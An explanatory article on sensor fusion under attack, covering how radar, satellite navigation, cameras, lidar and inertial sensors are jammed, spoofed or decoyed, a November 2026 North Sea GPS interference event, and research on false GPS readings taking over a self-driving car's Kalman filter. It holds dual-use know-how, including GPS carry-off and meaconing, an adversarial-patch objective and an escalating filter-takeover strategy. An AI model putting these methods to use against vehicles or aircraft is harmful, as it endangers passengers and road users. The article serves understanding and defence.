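# Sensor fusion under jamming, spoofing and contradictory inputs

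## What is sensor fusion, and what does each sensor contribute?

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate of what is there and where it is. A self-driving car combines camera images, radar and lidar to locate the pedestrians and vehicles around it. Aircraft correct their inertial navigation with satellite positions, and a drone-detection system at an airport may match a radar track with a camera picture and a radio signal. Engineers call each kind of sensing a modality.

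Systems usually combine several types of sensor because each type misses something. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, adds that duplicate measurements let a system keep working through a noise spike or a dropout. It also points out that some quantities can only be measured by combining sensors. For example, a single camera cannot distinguish a small near object from a large far one, but a camera paired with motion sensors can recover the true scale.

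These benefits depend on assumptions about how sensors err. Fog and worn parts make those assumptions less accurate, and an opponent can deliberately make them false.

### What each sensor measures

Radar and lidar are active sensors, which emit radio waves or laser pulses and measure what comes back. Cameras, thermal imagers and radio receivers are passive, so they depend on light, heat or radio signals from the scene. *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (2025), a paper on sensing drones with mobile-network equipment, notes that a live radio link is the easiest thing about a drone to detect, but that radar can still find a drone that transmits nothing.

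| Sensor | What it measures | Where it is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar | Range, direction and speed along the line of sight, from reflected radio waves | Small targets at long range; clutter; too coarse for fine detail |
| Lidar | Distance to surfaces, as a cloud of 3D points, from reflected laser light | Fog, heavy rain, snow |
| Electro-optical (EO) camera | Visible or near-visible light: shape, colour, texture, bearing | Darkness, glare, fog, rain, obstructions; poor at depth |
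| Thermal camera | Infrared radiation from warm objects | Objects close to the temperature of their background; obstructions |
| Passive radio-frequency (RF) receiver | Transmissions from the target; several receivers together can locate it | Silent targets; badly placed receivers; reflected signals |
| GNSS receiver (satellite navigation, such as GPS) | Its own position and the time | Streets between tall buildings, foliage, any radio interference |
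| Inertial sensors | The platform's own acceleration and rotation rate | Errors that grow with time |

In their 2025 review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, Wei, Qin and colleagues rate radar's performance for vehicles as high in rain, fog and darkness. They rate lidar high at night, medium in rain and poor in fog, and cameras medium at night and poor in rain and fog. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they concern roads. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of drone detection, lists clutter and interference among radar's main problems in cities.

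Satellite navigation and inertial sensing complement each other because they have opposite weaknesses. A GNSS receiver uses signals from at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns, which are its three position coordinates and a clock correction. Its error stays bounded however long the journey lasts. But the signals are very weak when they arrive. They also carry no authentication, so most devices accept whatever they receive, according to *GPS Interference*, a briefing from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

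An inertial unit needs no outside signal, but its estimates drift. It adds up rotation rates to get its orientation, uses the orientation to subtract gravity from the measured acceleration, then integrates the remainder once for velocity and again for position. A small error early in this chain grows quickly. A tilt error of a tenth of a degree leaves about 0.017 m/s² of gravity in the acceleration, which causes a position error of roughly 31 m after one minute.

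### Early, mid-level and late fusion

Designers also choose how much to process each sensor's data separately before merging it. Wei and colleagues write the options as different orders of the same three operations: a merging step G; an encoder E, which turns data into features (numerical summaries that a neural network learns to extract); and a decoder H, which turns features into an output, such as a list of detected objects.

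Early fusion merges the raw data first, as in H(E(G(camera, radar))). CRF-Net, a camera-radar detector, projects radar points into the camera image. Since the points tend to lie on the ground plane, the network learns how far to extend each one upwards, then processes the combined image.

Mid-level fusion encodes each sensor's data separately and then merges the features. This can be written as H(G(E(camera), E(lidar))), where E encodes the data, G merges the features and H computes the output. BEVFusion does this by converting camera and lidar features into a shared top-down map of the scene.

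Late fusion merges each sensor's finished output, as in G(H(E(camera)), H(E(lidar))). CLOCs runs separate, complete image and lidar detectors, then matches their detections by geometry and object class.

Early fusion discards no data, but it needs near-perfect alignment. Gammelli and colleagues note that a milliradian of error in the angle between two sensors, barely noticeable in an image, can become a metre on the ground at long range. *InterFuserDVS* (2026), a paper on automated driving, mentions another risk, "modality collapse", in which the network learns to ignore the weaker input. Late fusion still works when only one modality is available, as *DecoratingFusion* (2025) observes, but it often performs worse because it merges information at the coarsest level. Mid-level fusion is currently the most common choice in driving research.

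Late fusion can also help people detect deception, because it keeps separate outputs that they can compare. An early or mid-level fusion model combines the evidence before it produces anything a person can read.

These labels are not used consistently. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes one depth-estimation model as late fusion because it joins radar and camera features after separate encoders. Under the scheme of Wei and colleagues, the same model would be mid-level fusion. It is therefore safer to check what a model merges than to rely on the label.

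### Why combining measurements helps

Suppose a radar and a camera both measure the distance to the same vehicle. The radar's error has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 5 m, the camera's 20 m. A plain average of the two would have an error of about 10.3 m, twice as bad as the radar alone. Inverse-variance weighting avoids this by giving each reading a weight proportional to one over the square of its standard deviation:

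- radar weight = (1/5²) / (1/5² + 1/20²) = 0.0400 / 0.0425 ≈ 0.94
- camera weight = (1/20²) / (1/5² + 1/20²) = 0.0025 / 0.0425 ≈ 0.06
- fused standard deviation = 1 / √0.0425 ≈ 4.85 m

If the radar reads 100 m and the camera 120 m, the fused distance is 101.2 m. Under the assumptions below, no other weighted average of the two readings has a smaller error. The Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for navigation and tracking, combines its prediction with the new measurement in the same way at each time step.

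Fusion improves on the radar alone by only 15 cm, and a small gain is typical when one sensor is much better than the other. Fusing two 5 m sensors would reduce the error to 3.5 m. Gains are larger when the sensors are good at different things. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with the same pair. Radar is accurate in range and less so sideways, a camera is accurate in bearing and poor in depth, and the fused position is accurate in both directions.

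Fusion can also help without improving accuracy. Dickerson, Kearney and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection and Tracking*, flew a drone over an outdoor test site and tracked it with one radar and a network of passive receivers. The raw receiver data had a mean error of 472 m, and one estimate was 4.8 km off, so the team first discarded readings that failed a plausibility test.

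| Track | Mean error | Share of flight covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar, after discarding | 21.0 m | 77.3% |
| Passive receivers, after discarding | 25.8 m | 57.9% |
| Fused | 21.9 m | 100% |

The receivers worked best on the part of the flight where the radar was weakest, so the two sensor types together covered the whole flight, though slightly less accurately than the filtered radar. The formula above would give a combined error of about 16 m if the two mean errors were treated as standard deviations. But the radar reported every quarter of a second and the receivers about every four seconds, so they seldom produced simultaneous readings to average. The radar's output had also probably already passed through its own tracking filter.

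The conditions were also favorable. The team set each sensor's error figures by comparing its readings with the drone's true position, which operators can't do when tracking a stranger's drone. The drone also carried a transmitter for the receivers to pick up.

### The assumptions behind the gain

The figure of 4.85 m is correct only if the two errors are independent, unbiased (zero on average) and of the stated size. The calculation does not test these conditions. The fused standard deviation depends only on the sensors' stated standard deviations, so if the radar reads 100 m and the camera 300 m, the formula returns 112 m, still with a calculated error of 4.85 m. Two such sensors should typically differ by about 21 m, and these differ by nearly ten times that.

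Sensors are independent less often than one might expect. Fog degrades cameras and lidar together, and two sensors on the same mount share its vibrations. Some dependencies are easy to overlook. The passive receivers in the drone test took their timing from GPS, so interference with satellite navigation could in principle also disrupt a radio-location network.

In the radar-camera example, a correlation above about 0.13 between the two errors makes the weighted average worse than the radar alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the average's true error is 5.4 m, but the formula still gives 4.85 m.

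When the correlation between two sensors' errors is unknown, Gammelli and colleagues recommend covariance intersection, a conservative rule that never gives an estimate more certainty than the inputs support. For a single distance, the rule's best setting is to keep the radar's 5 m and give the camera no weight.

### Degradation, jamming, spoofing and contradiction

Degradation is loss of sensor quality without an adversary, from fog, dirt, glare or a fault. It mainly breaks the assumption that the size of each sensor's error is known. If fog raises the camera's error from 20 m to 100 m and the system keeps using 20 m, the actual fused error is about 7.5 m. Degradation can also introduce bias. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a sonar that tends to overestimate distances when its pulses hit certain reflective materials. For satellite navigation, *Recognising, mitigating and adapting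 to GNSS interference (jamming or spoofing)*, guidance from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, lists radars, microwave links, solar activity and reflected signals among the unintentional causes of interference, and describes them as generally local and intermittent.

Jamming drowns a sensor's signal in interference, so the sensor measures badly or not at all. It deliberately breaks the same assumption, that the system knows each sensor's error, and usually by a wider margin. For example, a jammer might raise the radar's error from 5 m to 100 m. If the system still assumes 5 m, the fused error is about 94 m. The fused error falls to 19.6 m if the system knows the radar's new error, because it then shifts nearly all the weight to the camera. Most of the damage therefore comes from failing to notice the jamming, and in this respect a sensor that falls silent is less dangerous than one that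 keeps producing poor readings.

Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real, which violates the assumption of zero bias. The readings may be no noisier than usual. A false offset of 50 m in the radar moves the fused estimate by 47 m, while the same offset in the camera moves it by 3 m. The stated uncertainty does not change in either case.

Two readings contradict each other when they differ by more than their stated errors can explain. A contradiction indicates that an assumption is wrong, but not which one. It can also arise when both sensors are working correctly. The camera may be measuring one vehicle and the radar the one behind it, or a radar reading may arrive 30 milliseconds late, by which time a car at 30 m/s has moved 0.9 m. Both cases violate the formula's unstated assumption that the readings describe the same quantity at the same moment.

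Agreement between sensors also doesn't prove that their readings are correct. In the example, a spoofed radar offset of 30 m is well within the normal spread between radar and camera, but it still shifts the fused estimate by 28 m.

### How an adversary differs from noise

Averaging reduces random errors because they scatter around the true value. Averaging 100 independent radar readings, for example, reduces a random error of 5 m to 0.5 m. If every reading has the same false offset, averaging does not reduce it.

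An adversary chooses the size of the error, which can be small enough to look plausible or large enough to cause a collision. It also chooses which sensor to attack and when, for instance on a foggy night when the camera provides little evidence against a false radar reading. Inverse-variance weighting makes the most trusted sensor the most rewarding target, because its false readings receive a high weight based on its accuracy in normal conditions. Failure rates from normal operation are also a poor guide to behaviour under attack, since an adversary can make two sensors fail together even if they almost never do so by chance.

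A claim that a system is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can access and what they want. The attacker may know nothing about the system's internals (a black-box attack), everything about them (a white-box attack) or something in between. They might have access to the signals reaching one sensor, the objects in the scene or the data inside the computer. They may want to cause any error or a particular one, such as making one vehicle disappear from the output.

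Zhou and colleagues, who tested camera-radar models for driving, describe their threat model in full. Their attacker has no access to the model's parameters, alters either the camera image or the radar points but never both, and aims to degrade perception in general. They exclude attacks on lidar, communication links and the fusion software. The team applied the alterations to recorded driving data, not to sensors on a moving car. A model that did well in this test might still fail against an attacker who changes both inputs so that they agree. The test may also overstate how easy a model is to attack on a real road, where the attacker would have to produce the same alteration physically, at a distance and at the right moment.

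## How are sensors jammed, spoofed and decoyed?

An attacker interferes with a sensor through whatever it measures, such as radio waves for a radar or GNSS receiver, light for a camera or lidar, and heat for a thermal imager. Most published work on these attacks covers only their effect on the sensor, so there is much better evidence on how one sensor fails than on how a fused estimate then changes. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation. Researchers had tested only four of them against a system that fused several sensors.

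### Radar: noise and false echoes

A noise jammer transmits random radio energy in the radar's band, which raises the background noise that an echo has to stand out from. USAFA ECE's *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack*, a course text from the US Air Force Academy, divides noise jamming into spot, barrage and swept-spot. Spot jamming puts all the power on one frequency. Barrage jamming covers a wide band, so it also affects radars that change frequency, but a jammer that covers ten times the radar's bandwidth gets only a tenth of its power into the receiver. Swept-spot jamming moves a narrow signal across the band, so it jams each frequency with concentrated power but only part of the time.

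Distance favours the jammer. The radar's pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. Noise from a jammer on the target makes only the return trip and weakens with the square. If R is the distance and σ (the radar cross-section) measures how strongly the target reflects, then:

- echo ∝ σ / R⁴
- jamming ∝ 1 / R²
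- jamming-to-echo ratio ∝ R² / σ

At twice the distance, the echo is 16 times weaker but the jamming is only 4 times weaker, so the echo-to-jamming ratio is four times lower. As the target approaches, the ratio rises until the echo stands out from the jamming at the burn-through range. This range is proportional to the square root of σ. If a radar burns through at 20 km against one aircraft, an aircraft with the same jammer that reflects a quarter as much can approach to 10 km before the radar burns through.

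A stand-off jammer stays back while another aircraft approaches the radar, so its noise arrives at a constant strength. But the approaching aircraft's echo grows 16-fold each time its distance from the radar halves.

Jamming noise still shows the jammer's direction, which is also the target's direction if the jammer is on the target. A British radar network, in service until the early 1980s, tracked jamming aircraft by combining what several stations received from them. A fusion system may therefore still be able to use a radar under noise jamming as a bearing sensor, provided the software treats it as one.

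A deceptive jammer sends back copies of a radar's own pulse, and each copy appears as a target. The radar calculates distance from the delay between pulse and echo, with each extra microsecond adding 150 m. Because a copy can't leave before the pulse has arrived, the false targets normally appear farther away than the jammer, unless the jammer can predict the next pulse.

A jammer can also capture an existing track. A tracking radar monitors a narrow window of delays around the last echo. The jammer first returns a stronger copy of the radar's pulse that coincides with the real echo, then delays the copy a little more with each pulse. The window follows the stronger signal away from the aircraft's echo. Some radars track speed instead, using the frequency shift of the echo, and a jammer can mislead them in the same way by gradually changing the frequency of its copy.

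Car radars are vulnerable to related attacks. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have made these radars report objects that weren't there, miss real ones and misjudge distance or angle. Some of the attacks needed no advance knowledge of the radar's signal, and passive tags made of engineered material created false objects or hid real ones without transmitting. But the false signal fades with distance, faking an angle requires precise control, and making a false object move convincingly requires an unbroken sequence of false signals.

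### Satellite navigation: drowned signals and captured receivers

GNSS signals are weak when they arrive because they come from so far away. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, according to ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*. A transmitter 20 km from the receiver is a thousand times closer, so each watt it sends arrives about a million times stronger, ignoring antennas and obstacles. Spoofing is harder than jamming because the false signal has to pass for a real one.

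A receiver identifies each satellite by a repeating code. It generates its own copy of the code and shifts the copy in time until the two match. The shift gives the signal's travel time and therefore the distance. A tracking loop then keeps the copy aligned as the satellite and receiver move.

A spoofer transmits the same codes as the satellites. If its signal starts out closely aligned with the real one and slightly stronger, the tracking loop can't separate the two and follows the false signal as its timing shifts. A one-microsecond shift changes the measured distance to that satellite by 300 m. Zhang and colleagues call this a "carry-off" attack. It requires a close match in frequency, phase and timing, which is difficult against a moving vehicle whose position the attacker knows only roughly. If the false signals agree with one another, the receiver's equations still have a consistent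 solution, so the solution alone doesn't reveal the attack.

*Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (Marata, Jaramillo-Civill and colleagues, 2025) also describes meaconing, in which an attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them after a delay. The victim's receiver calculates the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own. The delay is the same for every satellite, so the receiver treats it as an error in its own clock. Authentication is of limited use against meaconing because a replayed signal still carries any proof of origin the satellite included.

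Cruder spoofing makes a receiver's reported time and position jump. At Jammertest 2024, a Norwegian field exercise where organisers may legally transmit interference, Marata and colleagues exposed a receiver to progressively stronger false signals. Nothing happened at first, but then the receiver's clock shifted by five hours and its reported position by more than 250 km at the same moment.

That receiver recovered soon after the spoofing ended, but others may not. *Experiences with GNSS interference* (2026) warns that spoofing can corrupt a receiver's stored almanac, the rough orbit data it uses to find satellites. A fresh almanac takes 12.5 minutes to download, yet some receivers may stay unreliable for hours, depending on how they handle the data. False positions and times can also spread from the receiver into other aircraft systems.

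### The North Sea interference of 9 November 2026

On the evening of 9 November 2026, aircraft over the southern North Sea, the Netherlands, eastern England and north-western Germany lost satellite navigation for about 20 minutes. The Hungarian news report *Több tucat utasszállító gépnél lépett fel váratlan navigációs zavar egyszerre* (Infostart, 2026) gives some of the radio calls. At 18:19 a KLM crew reported that both of its satellite navigation systems had failed. Two minutes later a Lufthansa pilot reported losing one system, and shortly afterwards the other. A second receiver of the same type gave no protection because the same interference reached both. Crews still had inertial navigation, ground-based radio aids and help from controllers, and Dutch air traffic control said safety was never at risk.

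Counts of the affected aircraft range from seven to about 140. Hexbird's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026), an analysis by an aviation data group, reports about 80 between 18:08 and 18:27 Dutch time. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) cites a count of around 50 from another tracking site, GPSwise. The highest figure comes from LBC's *Russian warship suspected of jamming GPS on 140 flights off UK coast*.

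Dutch controllers, by contrast, had reports from seven aircraft, all bound for Schiphol. British controllers had none, even though LBC reported that around 40 of the affected aircraft were in or near UK-controlled airspace. Most of the gap arises because the trackers looked for degraded position data in the signals that aircraft broadcast, while controllers knew only what crews told them. The trackers' own counts probably differ because they chose different areas and thresholds.

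Hexbird points out that GPSJAM, a public interference map, stayed green that day. According to ERR News, such maps turn an area red when more than 10 percent of the aircraft that crossed it in 24 hours detected interference. A 19-minute event can easily fall below that threshold.

Dutch controllers consider jamming the likely cause, but nobody has established who was responsible. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) places the estimated source 148 to 204 km north of the Dutch island of Texel, at a height consistent with a ship. An aircraft at 10 km altitude has a line of sight to ships roughly 400 km away, so one ship could interfere with receivers across a very large area of sky while leaving most receivers on the ground unaffected.

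Six Russian-flagged vessels were in the wider area, and a Russian warship was escorting three of them. A former naval intelligence officer told The i Paper that he thought the warship was the most likely source, citing the location and the short duration. LBC reports that Hexbird could not determine from its analysis whether the convoy was the source. The Dutch regulator was still investigating in mid-November.

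### Visible-light and thermal cameras

Dazzle is the optical equivalent of noise jamming. A bright light, whether an attacker's or the low sun, saturates the pixels it falls on, so they record their maximum value regardless of what is behind it. Scatter in the lens spreads the light to neighbouring pixels, and if the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the rest of the scene goes dark.

Other light attacks are invisible to people because they use infrared, which some cameras register. Zhang and colleagues list attacks in which infrared light produced false detections or made a detector misread a traffic signal.

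Obscurants such as smoke and dust scatter or absorb light between the camera and the scene, and their effect depends on wavelength. Fine particles scatter visible light (about 0.5 micrometres) far more than the 10-micrometre radiation that many thermal cameras detect, so a thermal camera can often see through thin smoke. Larger or strongly absorbing particles block both wavelengths. Ordinary smoke barely affects radar, whose wavelengths are thousands of times longer than those of light.

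Thermal cameras can also be fooled because they measure radiation, not temperature. A surface's total radiated power is proportional to εT⁴, where T is its absolute temperature and ε (emissivity) describes how efficiently it radiates. Heating a surface from 27°C to 37°C increases its radiation by about 14%. A coating that lowers emissivity by 10% makes a 27°C surface look about 8°C cooler, ignoring heat reflected from the surroundings. A heated panel can therefore imitate a running engine, and insulation, cooling or a coating can make a vehicle's radiation more like that of its background.

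A burning flare emits far more infrared than the aircraft engine it protects, so a simple heat-seeking missile that steers towards the brightest source will turn towards the flare. An imaging sensor has more information for telling the two apart, because a flare differs from an aircraft in shape, motion and the relative amounts of radiation it emits at different wavelengths.

In all these thermal cases the camera measures correctly, so a test of the camera would find no fault. The error arises when software or a person infers an object from the measurement.

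Adversarial patches, printed patterns optimised to make a neural network err, also leave the camera working normally. To hide a person, for example, the attacker looks for the pattern p that minimises

average over t of s(t(x, p))

where x is an image of the person, t is a random change of angle, distance or lighting, and s is the detector's confidence that it has found someone. The attacker adjusts the pattern repeatedly until s stays low across the whole range of changes. Averaging over t matters because a pattern tuned to one exact image tends to fail when the camera moves.

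An attacker with full access to the network can calculate which adjustments will help. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 physical attacks on computer vision, six of which did not use such access. Patches are still hard to use on the road because the printed pattern is fixed while the view of it changes constantly. Zhang and colleagues consider reliable results difficult, though possible, when both vehicle and target are moving.

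### Lidar: added and missing points

A lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse's return, and each nanosecond corresponds to 15 cm. An attacker who fires a laser pulse into the sensor at the right moment adds a point where there is no surface. Enough of these points, suitably arranged, can make a detector report a ghost vehicle. If the detector is a neural network, a few points can be enough when their arrangement is optimised.

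The attacker can also remove points by overwriting or masking genuine returns. If the lidar keeps only one return per direction and records the false one, the real surface disappears from the data. Some attacks need no laser. In published experiments, specially shaped or reflective objects, even pieces of cardboard, have misled lidar models.

Zhang and colleagues are cautious about how dangerous laser injection is in practice. It covers only a limited angle and produces relatively few points. Newer lidars also vary their pulse timing or mark their pulses to recognise their own, though researchers have published attacks on these models too. It remains difficult to create a convincing ghost less than 5 m ahead, which would trigger emergency braking directly. Zhang and colleagues consider it more feasible to create a ghost at medium range that appears to move towards the car's path, which could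 lead the car's software to predict a collision and make the car brake.

An attack on another sensor can also cause errors in processed lidar data. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s moves 3 m during a tenth-of-a-second lidar scan, so the software uses the vehicle's estimated motion to correct the points. In one published attack, false GNSS signals distorted this correction and made object detection worse. Designing the attack relied on the victim's own lidar data, which a real attacker is unlikely to have.

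### Passive receivers and inertial sensors

The simplest way to defeat a passive radio receiver is to transmit nothing. A drone that flies a stored route, or that its pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable, has no radio link to detect. This silence is hard to identify as an attack because the receiver's output looks the same as for an empty sky. A drone that does transmit can partly hide its signal by keeping it weak and spreading it over a wide band, because the intended receiver knows the code needed to recombine the signal and the passive receiver does not.

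An attacker can also use a cheap transmitter to imitate a drone's control link or a radar's pulses, suggesting a drone or radar that isn't there. A network of receivers locates a transmitter from differences in the signal's arrival time, and a single transmitter produces the differences that match its own position. Imitation therefore misleads such a network about what is transmitting more easily than about where it is. Attacks on timing can disturb the location as well. If GPS sets one station's clock wrong by 100 nanoseconds, the distance calculated from that station's arrival time is wrong by 30 m.

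Inertial sensors contain tiny vibrating or spring-mounted parts. Sound at the right pitch makes these parts resonate, and the sensor registers motion that never happened. The same effect can disrupt a camera's stabiliser and blur its image. Zhang and colleagues judge these attacks fragile, because the source has to be close and well aligned, and mounting or shielding changes the result.

### Why jamming is easier to notice than spoofing

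Jamming usually produces recognisable signs that a sensor is failing, whereas spoofing produces none. When a sensor is jammed, the background noise rises, the picture washes out or the position disappears. These signs may not show whether the cause is hostile, but they are a reason to trust the sensor less.

Aviation records reflect this difference. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), a risk assessment by the airlines' trade body, uses data from the aircraft themselves. It reports about 1.5 million instances of GPS signal loss over 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025, or roughly one for every 20 flights. Spoofing figures depend more on people noticing the problem. Dutch crews filed 163 spoofing reports in 2023 and 1,318 in 2024, according to NH Nieuws' *Extreme toename van meldingen over verstoring GPS-signaal in Nederlandse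 cockpits*, which adds that the effects sometimes show up only later. The true number of cases is probably higher.

The US Army has used jamming to protect against spoofing. Some tests near its White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico involve false GPS signals. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), the Army placed powerful jammers along the perimeter to drown out these signals before they could mislead civilian aircraft. Losing GPS can also be dangerous, and US accident investigators at the NTSB are examining whether the range played a role in the fatal crash of a medical flight in May 2026.

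The visibility ratings below are judgements based on how each attack works, and they describe typical cases. Some attacks are easier or harder to detect than is typical for their kind. A sudden 250 km jump in position is easy to spot. Marata and colleagues describe "systematic jamming", which disrupts only selected parts of the satellites' data, needs less power than ordinary jamming and is nearly undetectable.

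| Sensor | What the attack does | Visible to the victim? | Effect on other sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar | Noise hides the echo but leaves a bearing | Yes | Other receivers in the same band |
| Radar | False echoes add targets or pull a track away | Seldom at first | None directly |
| GNSS receiver | Jamming removes position and time | Usually | All GNSS receivers in reach; networks that take their timing from GPS |
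| GNSS receiver | Spoofing gives a false position or time | Yes if it jumps, seldom if it drifts | Anything that uses the position or time, including lidar correction |
| EO camera | Dazzle or smoke hides the scene | Yes | Smoke can also affect lidar and thermal cameras |
| EO camera | A patch hides or invents an object for the neural network | Seldom; a person may notice the pattern | Usually none |
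| Thermal camera | Flares, heating, cooling or coatings change the apparent heat | Flares yes, treated surfaces seldom | Flares also glare in visible light |
| Lidar | Laser pulses add or remove points | Seldom, unless the points are physically implausible | None directly |
| Passive RF receiver | Silence hides a target; imitation invents one | Seldom | None; radar and cameras can still check |
| Inertial sensors | Sound creates false motion | Sometimes, if the motion is implausible | Can blur stabilised cameras |

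## How can one false input take over a navigation filter?

The weighted average of radar and camera combined two readings from a single moment. A moving vehicle needs an estimate that carries over from one moment to the next, and a Kalman filter maintains one. Most such filters also have a gate, a test that rejects any measurement too far from the filter's prediction. A gate stops crude false inputs, such as a satellite position that jumps sideways by 10 m. But the gate's width depends on the filter's own uncertainty, and a false input that passes at the wrong moment can cause the filter to reject correct measurements from other sensors.

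### The four steps of a Kalman filter

Take a self-driving car that tracks a single number, its sideways position on the road. The filter stores an estimate x and a variance P, the square of the estimate's standard deviation. It then repeats four steps:

1. Predict. The inertial sensors indicate that the car has moved sideways by u, so the predicted position is x⁻ = x + u. These sensors are imperfect, so the variance grows by a fixed amount Q: P⁻ = P + Q.
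2. Innovation. A GPS or lidar reading z arrives. The innovation is its distance from the prediction: ν = z − x⁻.
3. Gain. The filter calculates how much of the innovation to use: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), where R is the variance of the measurement.
4. Update. The new estimate is x = x⁻ + Kν, and its variance is P = (1 − K)P⁻.

The gain K is the inverse-variance weight from the radar-camera example, with the prediction replacing one sensor. If the standard deviation is 5 cm for the prediction and 10 cm for the GPS reading, K is 0.2. A reading 10 cm to the right of the prediction then moves the estimate 2 cm to the right.

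As with the weighted average, the stated uncertainty does not depend on the values of the readings, so it shrinks after every reading the filter accepts, even a false one. Real filters track position, velocity and orientation together, with matrices in place of these single numbers, but the steps are the same.

### The chi-squared gate

Before the update, the filter can check whether the innovation is plausible. If both stated variances are right, the innovation should have a variance of S = P⁻ + R. The gate accepts the reading only if

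ν² / S ≤ 3.841

When the errors are normally distributed, the left-hand side has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.841 only 5% of the time. An innovation therefore fails the test if it is larger than 1.96 standard deviations. Designers added the test to deal with occasional bad readings, such as a GPS signal that has bounced off a building. Some filters discard a reading that fails, and others apply only part of it.

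Because S includes P⁻, the gate widens as the filter's uncertainty grows. The gain also rises, so the filter's estimate moves further towards any measurement it accepts. The table shows both effects for a measurement variance of 0.01 m² (a standard deviation of 10 cm).

| | Confident filter | Unsure filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the prediction, P⁻ | 0.0025 m² | 0.04 m² |
| Largest error the gate accepts, √(3.841 × S) | 0.22 m | 0.44 m |
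| Gain, K | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Resulting shift of the estimate | 0.04 m | 0.35 m |
| Variance after the update, P | 0.002 m² | 0.008 m² |

The unsure filter admits a lie twice as large and believes it four times as much, so the estimate moves eight times as far.

The next accurate reading matters even more. Suppose a second sensor, also with a variance of 0.01 m², now reports the car's true position, and neither filter's variance has grown since the false reading. In the confident filter, the accurate reading is 4 cm from the estimate and the gate accepts anything within 21 cm, so the filter starts to correct its error. Five such readings would halve the error. In the other filter, the accurate reading is 35 cm from the estimate. The false reading has reduced this filter's variance so much that the gate now accepts only readings within 26 cm, so the filter rejects the true position.

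The attacker can then move the false readings further away, because the gate measures distance from the current estimate, not from the car's real position. The next false reading can be 0.61 m from the real position, which would have failed the gate at the start, and accepting it moves the estimate to 0.47 m from the real position. As long as false readings keep passing, they also keep the variance low and the gate narrow, so the filter rejects readings from the unspoofed sensor.

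If the uncorrupted sensor is less accurate, the gate takes longer to reject its readings, but they correct less of the error. With a variance of 0.04 m², its first reading would pass the gate and remove only 6 cm of the 35 cm error.

Tightening the threshold does not help much. The largest accepted error is proportional to the threshold's square root, so halving the error means cutting the threshold to a quarter of its value, or 0.96. The filter would then discard about a third of genuine readings, and each discarded reading increases the filter's uncertainty, which widens the gate again.

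### Take-over in Baidu Apollo

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, looked for this weakness in the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese self-driving system that was already running taxi services. The software used a Kalman filter to combine inertial data with positions from a high-end GPS receiver, updated once a second, and a lidar locator, which matched laser scans to a detailed map five times a second. A chi-squared gate screened the readings. Baidu's developers had reported an accuracy of 5.4 cm. The design was typical of its time, as 14 of 18 localisation papers at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 also used a Kalman filter.

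Small sideways errors matter because the car steers by its position estimate. If false GPS readings push the estimate to the right of the lane's centre, the controller steers left, and the real car drifts left. The team calculated that on a local road an error of 0.895 m takes the car off the pavement and one of 2.405 m puts it in the oncoming lane.

Shen and colleagues first searched for the largest error that false GPS readings could cause. They used a four-minute recording of a real drive in Sunnyvale, California, and examined attacks lasting ten GPS readings, or ten seconds. At each reading they tried offsets of up to 10 m on either side to find the one that moved the estimate furthest. Fusion mostly protected against even these upper-bound attacks, 71% of which caused less than 50 cm of deviation. The gate limited the effect of the first false reading to about 6 cm, and five lidar readings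 arrived to correct it before the next GPS reading. In a synthetic drive without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate by more than 7.6 cm.

However, 14% of the attacks on the real drive moved the estimate by more than 2 m. In each of these attacks, the deviation grew roughly exponentially, as it does in a filter whose only source of position is GPS. The logs showed that the lidar readings had started to fail the gate, so they could no longer correct the estimate. The team named this the take-over effect. Apollo's filter also estimated velocity, which probably increased the deviation, because a run of false positions can give the filter a false sideways speed that carries the estimate further between readings.

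Take-overs correlated most strongly with high uncertainty in the filter at the start (0.42) and high uncertainty reported by the lidar locator during the attack (0.44). These correlations are moderate, but the formulas above give an independent reason to expect both. Ordinary sensor noise and poor map matching occasionally produce these conditions without an adversary, which explains why the noise-free drive had no take-overs.

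An attacker outside the car can't see the filter's uncertainty, so Shen and colleagues designed FusionRipper, an attack in which the attacker follows the car, applies a modest false offset and watches for drift. Visible drift suggests that the filter's uncertainty has grown, and the attacker then enlarges the offset rapidly. The researchers tested the attack on six recorded drives, the Apollo one and five from the public KAIST Complex Urban dataset. Four were on local roads and two on highways.

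| Test | Off the road | Into the wrong lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two minutes, best parameters for each drive; lowest rate among the six | 97% | 91.3% |
| Parameters found offline; average over the five KAIST drives | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Two minutes of random false offsets; Apollo drive | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The filter resisted most ten-second attacks but often failed during longer ones, largely because a longer attack has more chances to succeed. About 24% of the ten-second attacks reached the 0.895 m needed to leave the road. If each of the twelve ten-second periods in two minutes offered an independent 24% chance, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. Real periods aren't independent, but the calculation shows why waiting helps the attacker. Removing either the waiting or the escalation cut the off-road rate on the Apollo drive from 98% to 14% or less.

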